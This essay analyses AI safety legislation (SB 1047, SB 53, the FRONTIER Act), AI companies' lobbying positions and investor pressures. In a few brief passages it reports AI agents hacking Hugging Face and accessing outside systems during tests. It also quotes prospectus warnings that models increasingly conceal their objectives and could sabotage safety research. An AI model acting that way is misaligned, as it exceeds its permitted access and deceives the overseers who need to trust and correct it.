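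Trade groups kept making this objection after legislators had softened the bill. On 23 August an industry coalition complained of liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses" by third parties, in a letter published by CCIA (2024), the computer industry association that also fought the RAISE Act. By then the bill required only reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributed some of the disagreement to different philosophies of regulation and some to potential misreadings of the text, and the coalition's complaint seems to reflect both.

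### State or federal authority

In the letter for OpenAI, Kwon argued that weapons risks should be left to the federal government because its agencies already had the expertise, and states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mainly regulates. States could still deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

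The internet is an awkward example, because California passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality when Congress did not act. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Lovely reports that Wiener, who wrote the net neutrality law, said telecoms companies had also insisted on a federal solution while making one impossible. Wiener too would have preferred "one strong federal law" on AI but did not expect to get it. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

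Congress has not yet acted. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled at the end of September 2026, two years after the veto of SB 1047. In 2024 OpenAI was asking California to leave the job to Congress, which had no comparable bill close to passing, though OpenAI had a fair point about who knows most about biological weapons.

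### Models or uses

The Platformer article *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* traces the whole debate to whether the system or its user is to blame when AI causes harm. Meta had the most reason to blame the user, because it releases its Llama models for anyone to download and modify and cannot monitor how people use them or take them back. It argued that developers held responsible for every later use would stop releasing models openly, which would hurt the start-ups that build on them.

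Anthropic replied that no court would blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse. Open release weakens this reply in one way, because users can remove the safeguards. It also makes the decision to release more important, because the developer cannot correct a mistake later.

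Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, offered a third option. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that regulating only the uses of AI would not be enough, but that models were also the wrong thing to regulate. Developers change them almost weekly, and a threshold based on computing power soon covers smaller firms. Such thresholds had also missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball therefore wanted to regulate the companies at the frontier, including their research practices and the models they use only internally. This avoids some of the technical problems, though legislators would still need a threshold to decide which companies to regulate.

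### Who is competent to audit

Anthropic also doubted that a new agency could judge frontier developers, because its staff would have no experience building such models and its political agenda might change. Supporters of an agency could reply that developers have the experience but also the strongest reason to judge themselves favorably. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Markup that he did not trust the company to follow its own procedures when money, power and reputation were at stake.

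Ball proposed letting the government license several private bodies that would compete to certify developers. A developer that joined voluntarily and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball included safeguards against this, but the legal protection would give developers a strong incentive to get around them. If the safeguards failed, victims would lose their claims and gain very little safety in return.

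Companies that accept outside checks in principle can still disagree about particular ones. In 2026 Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 in broad terms. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Anthropic proposed a list of changes and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. Legislators made some of the changes in mid-August.

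| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The bill after the August amendments |
| --- | --- |
| No penalties before harm, except for a missing or dishonest protocol or an imminent danger | Civil penalties only after harm or for an imminent danger; the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
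| Make the quality of the protocol count in liability cases | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties | A civil penalty for lying to the government |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not narrowed as Anthropic wanted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Anthropic still considered the deadline too short |

Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care". Lovely thought that Anthropic had got most of what it wanted. He quoted Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who supported the bill, as saying that the loss of early penalties mattered less than it seemed, because lawyers would scare most companies into complying anyway. Cohen listed optional audits among the requests that legislators refused. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener thought the changes took account of many of the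 industry's concerns.

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was "not certain of this". It saw honesty as the main benefit, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety protocol or test results. Its main worry was that auditors would have to judge something as vague as reasonable care. Amodei thought companies like his could manage the burden of compliance. Kwon's letter for OpenAI, which predicted that engineers would leave the state, has the same date and is about the same amended bill.

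Amodei also wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, once the industry knew which practices worked. Anthropic asked for a government blocking power 22 months later, so its change of position in 2026 roughly followed the timetable it had set out. This is good evidence that at least part of its objection in 2024 was about how the rules were designed.

### Whether compromise produced a stronger law

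In December 2026 Amodei defended the bargaining, arguing that the original bill could not have become law and that compromise was the way to get the strongest bill that could. The first claim is very plausible, since Newsom vetoed even the softened version. Lovely reported that the bill's supporters had watered it down to avoid a veto, because the legislature had not overridden one since 1979.

The second claim is more doubtful, because the compromise did not produce a law in 2024 either. The bill's chances also depended partly on what companies said about it, and Newsom had little reason to fear industry criticism if he vetoed it. An early, unqualified endorsement from Anthropic might have helped, but it probably would not have been decisive, since OpenAI, Google, Meta, the trade groups and several Californian members of Congress all opposed the bill. Some of these members acknowledged the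 amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Supporters of the bill were impatient with Anthropic. Its July letter said sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", although a catastrophe would endanger other people too. Cohen called that line "jaw-dropping" and wrote that he would be "devastated" if Anthropic still opposed the bill after the amendments. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* was milder, concluding that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but eventually supported the bill. That slightly overstates Anthropic's support, since its letter to Newsom weighed the pros and cons and did not ask him to sign.

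### Salib's argument

The legal scholar Peter Salib noticed the same pattern among writers with no AI company to protect. They agreed that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and wanted targeted rules, but opposed each targeted bill. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, examined Kevin Frazier's case against New York's RAISE Act. Frazier objected that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked resources, that words like "appropriate" were ambiguous and that there might be too few auditors. Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had raised similar objections to SB 1047.

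Salib argued that most of these criticisms apply to any law, though he did not think they were exactly wrong. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and every fixed cost hurts a small firm more than a large one. Such an objection can be a reason to amend a bill, but to justify defeating it, a critic also has to describe a better law and give reasons to think a legislature will offer it. Salib expected the defeat of a decent bill to lead to a worse law or none.

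To illustrate how demanding this is with invented numbers, suppose an ideal law is worth 100, the bill on offer 60 and no law 0. If defeating the bill leads either to the ideal law or to nothing, a critic should want to defeat it only if the ideal law is more than 60 percent likely to follow. Any delay raises this threshold, because the danger continues in the meantime. A critic can avoid this requirement mainly by arguing that the bill would do lasting damage. Anthropic came close to this argument in 2024, when it warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole idea of regulating catastrophic risk.

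Salib was also right that the first state law on a subject cannot create a patchwork. Later states can copy it, as the similarity between the RAISE Act and SB 1047 suggests, and Congress can still preempt state laws if they conflict. This argument is somewhat weaker now that both California and New York have laws on frontier AI.

Events after SB 1047's defeat fit Salib's prediction fairly well. Newsom convened a working group, and California had no such law until a year later, when he signed SB 53, a milder one that relies mainly on disclosure. Salib was too pessimistic about Congress in one respect, because by July 2026 a serious safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was before it, though it had not passed. He also wrote that he saw little description of a better law from the objectors. Ball had published a detailed proposal two months earlier, but had less evidence that any legislature would adopt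 it.

### A test of sincerity

Salib's demand can be turned into a test for companies. A company that objects to a rule passes if it names an alternative it would accept and supports that alternative when someone offers it. The alternative has to address the same danger, and a legislature has to be able to pass it reasonably soon. Otherwise, naming it doesn't show that the company would accept a binding rule against that danger.

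Anthropic's record fits this explanation best. In July 2024 it listed its conditions for supporting SB 1047, and it moved towards the bill when legislators met some of them. It later endorsed SB 53 before it passed. But Anthropic had written in its 2024 letter that transparency alone would leave companies free to adopt very weak protocols, and that the law should add harder incentives such as liability. A year later it praised SB 53 for choosing disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous effort. This was harsher criticism of SB 1047 than Anthropic had given Newsom, and it suggests that the company had come to accept less than it once considered essential.

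In 2024, OpenAI did not name a usable alternative, because the federal bills it pointed to put no duties on the developer of a dangerous model. It did name one in 2025, when it asked California to accept federal safety agreements or the European code as compliance, though it still argued against SB 53. In September 2026 it backed the audit mandate in the FRONTIER Act, the kind of federal rule it had always said it wanted. That support came two years late and is only partial, because OpenAI has not endorsed the bill's blocking power.

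This explanation fits Meta least well. Sherman said that Meta shared the bill's goals but that industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. In 2025 the European code of practice set out agreed safety procedures, and Meta refused to sign it. If Meta objected only to other parts of the code, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

Google has passed the test in Europe, where it signed the European code, but not yet in the United States. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* gave its position on SB 1047 as "opposing unless amended", which implies that it would have accepted some version, but Google did not come out in support of the amended bill. It has also asked for a light federal framework without publicly backing a bill that would create one.

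California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed them the next day in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and require a delay before developers use a new model for AI research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorsed both, although a year earlier he would have rejected a bill like SB 27 for fear that the state would implement it badly.

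SB 27 is an especially good test of Anthropic because Amodei had asked for a waiting period and for pacing only a week before. Anthropic could reasonably object to the level of a particular limit, or to a limit that binds only companies California can regulate. It would find it harder to argue that the matter should wait for Congress, because it wrote when endorsing SB 53 that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

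## The argument that binding rules should wait

A well-drafted law can still come too early. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047 premature in 2024, and several AI companies have made their own versions of the argument, which rests on three premises:

1. Early rules rest on poor knowledge. Nobody yet knows which precautions work, so legislators will probably require the wrong ones.
2. Bad rules are hard to remove.
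3. Companies and governments will recognise dangerous capabilities in time to act.

If all three are true, a legislature that waits gets a better law and loses little. But if the warning comes too late, the harm happens before the better law is passed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

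The dilemma doesn't favour waiting, because regulators who wait learn more about a technology but lose control over it. The case for waiting also depends on the claim that rules, like technologies, become entrenched. Jack Clark of Anthropic made that claim in *Import AI 375* (June 2024), which looked back at GPT-2, a language model he had helped announce at OpenAI five years earlier. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. By 2024 a similar model cost about $20 to train, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Willison also quoted Clark's comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

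Clark concluded that "policy is a ratchet". In a passage reproduced in *GPT2 five years on*, he wrote that governments will never have less power in future than they are given today. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning because he thought it had discouraged the building of reactors in the United States. He therefore distrusted licences for AI development and new agencies that could hold up a release. He wanted governments to monitor AI capabilities instead, which he considered a good idea however the technology developed.

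The record on American AI rules gives only modest support to the claim that rules are hard to undo once adopted. President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump scrapped that requirement. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but legislators can provide for revision. SB 53 requires California to revisit the law every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State legislatures have also been fairly cautious so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

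### What waiting costs

The case for waiting depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. In a hypothetical example, a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion in harm. If that chance is 2 percent without the rule, the expected harm is $4 billion a year, so the rule prevents $2 billion of it and is worth having. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the rule prevents only $0.5 billion, half of what it costs. The rule breaks even at 1 percent. A legislature that puts the chance at 0.5 percent should therefore wait, provided it can act when the danger grows.

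But passing a law takes time. Suppose the chance will jump from 0.5 to 2 percent at some point, and that a law takes effect two years after the first warning. Each year at the higher risk without the rule costs society a net $1 billion.

| When the warning comes | Years at high risk without the rule | Net loss from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years before the jump | 0 | None |
| One year before | 1 | $1 billion |
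| At the jump | 2 | $2 billion |
| One year after | 3 | $3 billion |

Waiting works only if the warning comes at least two years before the jump. In this example, acting too soon is cheaper than acting too late. A rule that nobody needs yet wastes $0.5 billion a year, so it would have to take effect four years early to waste as much as a legislature would lose by waiting until the jump to start.

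The more harm a disaster would do, the lower the probability at which the rule breaks even. For a disaster that would do $2 trillion in harm, the rule breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. An executive who fears a catastrophe of that size can hardly defend waiting because it is still unlikely.

A better defence of waiting is that the early rule would target the wrong things. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth, it would save $0.4 billion a year even at the higher risk, and society would lose a net $0.6 billion a year until the legislature repealed it. Amodei had seen something like this in Anthropic's own safety policy. He wrote in June 2026 that when the company made a fixed list of requirements for future models, unimportant items were likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Anthropic could rewrite its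 policy when that happened, but a company bound by a flawed law would have to wait for the legislature to change it.

### Transparency as the first step

Anthropic's policy staff made the fullest argument for waiting. In the company's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Hank Dempsey, who led its work on state policy, wrote that catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and that company safety policies were still "wet clay". He said that enforcing standards before any harm occurred might suit a more mature industry.

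A month later Amodei told Governor Newsom that the speed of progress made regulation urgent but also made any particular rule likely to go out of date. He expected serious misuse in perhaps as little as one to three years, and thought prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps as little as two to three years. On Anthropic's estimates, the danger might well arrive before prescriptive rules made sense. If a law takes two years, legislators who wanted such rules by August 2026 had to start when Amodei wrote his letter.

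Anthropic seems to have seen the problem. Its *The case for targeted regulation*, published at the end of October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months. The company had good evidence of rapid progress. In a year, the best score on a test of real software engineering tasks had risen from 2 to 49 percent. On a hard science test, models had gone from 39 to 77 percent in ten months, while human experts scored 81 percent. The case for waiting relies on early warnings like this one, but the eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal law.

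As an interim step, Anthropic asked mainly for transparency. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it said that agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop, while methods of evaluating models went out of date within months. It therefore proposed that large developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, which would help policymakers decide whether they needed further rules.

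Starting with disclosure is sensible when knowledge is poor. In the worked example, a cheap disclosure rule that brought a late warning forward by one year would be worth $1 billion. But this approach requires two laws, and the second has to wait for evidence from the first. In 2025 Anthropic told Newsom's working group on AI that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, which on the earliest date left about fifteen months to collect the disclosures, learn from them and pass a stronger law. In April 2026 Anthropic still described transparency as the first step, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*.

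OpenAI relied much less on the timing argument in those years, and it resisted even the transparency step in California. OpenAI and Google made this argument most clearly in 2026, when they proposed that mandatory testing start only after the tests or the testing body were ready.

### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

In June 2026 Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. On safety, he cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain Anthropic's earlier caution. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape control, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them.

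He now thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Anthropic's summary, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He believed that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come not long after.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises. The government could block or reverse a release. Companies would also have to protect their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

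In 2024, Anthropic treated the immaturity of the field as a reason not to enforce standards before harm occurred. Its position had changed by 2026. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its *Advanced AI Framework* that no mature system of independent evaluation existed, but it still wanted developers to engage an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. It proposed to build the evaluation system while the duty was already in force.

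Amodei still argued that even stricter rules should wait. He wrote that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need more aggressive regulation, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." The two-year delay is a problem here too, especially if the next danger is only a year or two away. He partly allowed for this by asking governments to prepare for a faster response, and within about three months he was calling for coordinated pacing. He also worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress, so by his own estimate the wait had already been too long.

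### Regulation without a law

The case for waiting assumes that a legislature will eventually write a better law. In the summer of 2026, the federal government improvised instead. On 12 June, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* traced the dispute to Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards. The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for the severity of such a weakness, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the restrictions. OpenAI then negotiated with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, though Altman called the process "very productive".

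A company that resists an early statute may thus get sudden orders and private negotiations, which are harder to plan for. But that doesn't show Congress could have written a good standard in time. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, warned that a safety standard from the administration might be irrelevant within months. He also pointed out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so even a short delay can be very expensive. The risk that a standard will become outdated is a reason to let an agency update it, but that risk would be just as real in any later year, so it doesn't help legislators decide when to stop waiting.

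Other writers still thought legislators were moving too fast. A commentary in Lawfare quoted Amodei's own complaint about people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". After Mythos, that complaint is weaker for cyberattacks, but it still applies to dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Whether other companies moved

If companies had resisted binding rules only because the evidence was weak, they should have changed their positions once it became strong. OpenAI changed its position slowly and only in part. In early June, about a week before Amodei asked for a blocking power, Altman went to Washington to argue against making developers get government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Anthropic had already shown what Mythos could do, so the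 two companies drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. In July Lehane still warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, though he wanted federal testing to help prevent harm.

That month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory rules. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the wider calls for regulation to incidents in which models had accessed outside systems during tests. Lehane himself cited the recent jump in capabilities and wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He had abandoned the argument for delay, at least for the rules OpenAI was willing to accept.

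In July, Hassabis told Axios that current cyber risks were "warning shots" and proposed an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised his plan, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was said to be writing his own memo. Praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of which bill Microsoft or xAI would support.

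The order of events fits the timing explanation fairly well for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also fits other explanations, because the government intervened and the public mood changed in the same months. The case that a company was waiting for evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which had said in 2024 roughly when stricter rules might make sense. OpenAI gave no such date in its letter on SB 1047, so its later change of position is harder to distinguish from a response to pressure.

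### Laws that start at a stated capability

A legislature can avoid choosing between acting now and waiting by passing a law early whose duties begin only when a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. In the worked example, such a law would impose almost no burden while the risk was 0.5 percent, and it would apply as soon as the risk jumped to 2 percent because the two years of lawmaking would already be over.

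The idea comes partly from the companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an "if-then" structure that required stronger safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic called such policies a prototype for regulation, but it left open whether the state should set the standards. The transparency laws it later supported mostly let each company write its own thresholds. A company can loosen its own threshold as its models approach it, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Only the legislature could change a threshold set by statute.

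The difficulty is that the law needs a test that detects the capability promptly. If the test is a year late, society loses the same $1 billion as it would from a late warning. The Institute for Security and Technology objected in June 2026 that some of the most important capabilities have no agreed tests. OpenAI conceded this about recursive self-improvement, which it called potentially the defining safety issue of the coming decade. Computing power is easier to measure, but efficient training can produce a dangerous model with less of it, so Anthropic expected that a capability threshold might eventually be necessary.

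By the summer of 2026 all three leading companies accepted some form of threshold, but they disagreed about what should make testing mandatory.

| Proposal | Which models it covers | When outside testing becomes mandatory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Models above 10^25 training operations from developers with large AI revenue or research spending | Within six months of the law's enactment |
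| OpenAI, June 2026 | The most capable models, with details left open | Once the federal testing body, CAISI, has enough expertise and capacity |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Models that reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks | Once the tests prove effective |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis came closest to proposing a capability trigger, because benchmark scores would decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved sound, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. That requirement would be a stronger check than OpenAI's plan, which gives CAISI no power to block a release.

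Both plans delay the duty until the testers are ready. There are good reasons not to require a test that doesn't work, but a model can become dangerous before the testers are ready, which is the original problem with waiting. The condition also gives opponents an easy way to delay the duty. Axios reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million and, by one estimate, needed $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan. Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress could postpone mandatory testing indefinitely by not providing the money.

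## Investors, capital needs and stock market listings

The developers that would have to pass such tests depend on other people's money too. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, over 5,000 times CAISI's budget. That dependence may explain some of the lobbying, by these steps:

1. Training frontier models costs more than a young company earns, so it needs outside capital.
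2. Investors pay for expected growth, so the price they offer depends on how soon and how widely the company can sell its next models.
3. A law that could delay a release lowers that price.
4. Executives who need another round of funding therefore oppose the law or try to soften it.

No investor has to ask for anything, because executives can work out for themselves what would worry the people who fund them.

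As a hypothetical example, suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and investors discount future profits by 12 percent a year. A law that delays all its profits by one month lowers its value by about 1 percent, or $14 billion. If a rival also permanently takes 5 percent of its business during that month, the total loss rises to about $88 billion. A law that delays every company equally avoids most of the loss to rivals. If the law also cut the chance that a catastrophe would destroy the company by one percentage point, that would add $15 billion to its value, slightly more than the delay takes away.

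The last step is weaker for a very large company. A company worth $1.25 trillion that raises $20 billion sells about 1.6 percent of itself. If a law reduced its value by a tenth, the company would have to sell about 1.7 percent to raise the same amount, so its need for capital gives it little reason to fight the law. But its existing owners would lose $125 billion on paper. A company worth $10 billion that needs $5 billion is more exposed to the terms of its next round, because the same proportional fall in value would raise the share it must sell from 33 to 36 percent. The pressure should therefore come mostly from the next investors in a young company and from existing shareholders in a giant one.

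### What Anthropic and OpenAI have raised

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital raised | $141 billion before listing, then $81.3 billion | $122 billion in March 2026 alone |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $852 billion in March; now seeking $1.25 trillion |
| Current fundraising | Listing completed | Up to $20 billion |
| Stock market listing | Nasdaq, 19 November 2026 | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

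Anthropic's listing initially raised more than any before it, including SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, although American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

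Anthropic had also spent little of its earlier funding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that the company still had $131 billion and that in the first half of 2026 it had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. But he put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put them at $750 billion. The cash and the proceeds of the listing cover a little over a quarter of either figure, so customers or further investors will have to pay for the rest.

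OpenAI is in a weaker position. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). In September it sought up to $30 billion more at a much higher valuation. Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reports that the company had cut the target to about $20 billion by the end of October because some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. The Japanese group SoftBank had invested about $65 billion over several rounds but was now discussing only a few hundred million, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (金融界, 2026). An Emirati group was expected to invest the most.

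OpenAI has since moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had been considering a delay since June, when Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). These reports attribute OpenAI's difficulties to the market and the price, not to regulation.

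### How investors could influence a policy position

The most obvious way for investors to influence a company's position on regulation is through votes, but outside investors have few at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Even if Amazon and Google both disagreed with Anthropic's position on a bill, they could not remove anyone over it.

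OpenAI's history shows that an investor can have power over a company without a vote on its board. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Staff and Microsoft, the company's main backer, forced the board to reverse the decision within days (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to the staff who were threatening to leave.

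Several of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones, and the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have also invested, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The contracts may matter more than the shareholdings. Some require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills reports that a missed obligation could trigger defaults on other agreements and endanger its access to computing power. If Anthropic had to pay $750 billion evenly over ten years, for example, it would owe more than $6 billion a month, compared with revenue of $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments if a law stopped it from releasing new models for six months.

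This is a good reason for a company to fear a long compulsory pause. It explains much less of the opposition to SB 1047, which did not limit the pace of development and came before most of these commitments. Anthropic's suppliers have not dictated its policy either. Google supported preemption in 2025 while Anthropic opposed it, and the two companies disagreed again in 2026 over the Massachusetts proposal on independent evaluators.

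Employees are also shareholders, so a law that lowers the share price costs them money. At OpenAI in 2023 they helped defeat a board that was trying to exercise control. But many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably own shares in the companies they want to be able to slow down. Signing committed them to little, so this shows only that owning shares doesn't make staff oppose the idea of a slowdown.

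Investors can also make direct threats. In December 2026 Amodei said that an investor had threatened Anthropic over SB 1047. This is one party's account, given more than two years after the fight while he was defending how Anthropic had bargained over the bill, and it makes the company's hesitation easier to excuse. If the account is accurate, the threat did not stop Anthropic from writing to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The threat might help explain why the letter was so guarded, but so would the doubts about auditing that Anthropic raised in it. Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such threats are, because a company that gave in to one would have little reason to mention it.

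The legal duty to shareholders, which executives sometimes cite, is a poor excuse for lobbying against a safety law. American courts generally let directors decide what serves a company in the long run, and a director could reasonably judge that a law against catastrophes serves it. A listing still adds practical pressure, since the market reprices the company every day and shareholders may sue if it hides bad news. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* pointed out that going public would also make Anthropic less dependent on Google and Amazon. Many small shareholders who can't coordinate may well be easier to resist than two companies that supply its computing power.

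### Structures meant to protect the mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form protects directors who give up profit for safety but doesn't require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, so the victims of a dangerous model could not use that duty to make Anthropic more careful.

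Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic still charged more than it had planned, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for shares in an ordinary company with the same business.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help hold Anthropic to its public purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a class of shares that lets them choose directors but carries no right to profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees were to choose one of five directors at first, rising to three as time passed or as Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. The milestones are sensible because they strengthen the trust as the company takes on more investors.

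But the trust has limits. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy and wanted it to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders evaluate future models for catastrophic risk. A position on a safety bill could fall into either category. In June Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The prospectus places more of the power inside the company, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. On this reading, the structure protects Anthropic's founders from investors but gives the public much less protection from the founders.

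OpenAI's equivalent is a nonprofit foundation that controls the business, in a form OpenAI settled with the state attorneys general in October 2025. The events of 2023 cast doubt on whether a foundation can overrule management when the staff and the main backer object. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a good price.

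Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is publicly known to have changed its company's position on a bill, though they may have done so in private. Both companies had such a structure in 2025, when Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it, so having one does not by itself lead a company to accept binding rules.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. According to Mills, the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of the more specific warnings. Misaligned models could damage the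 safety research that they increasingly carry out. Models are also getting better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

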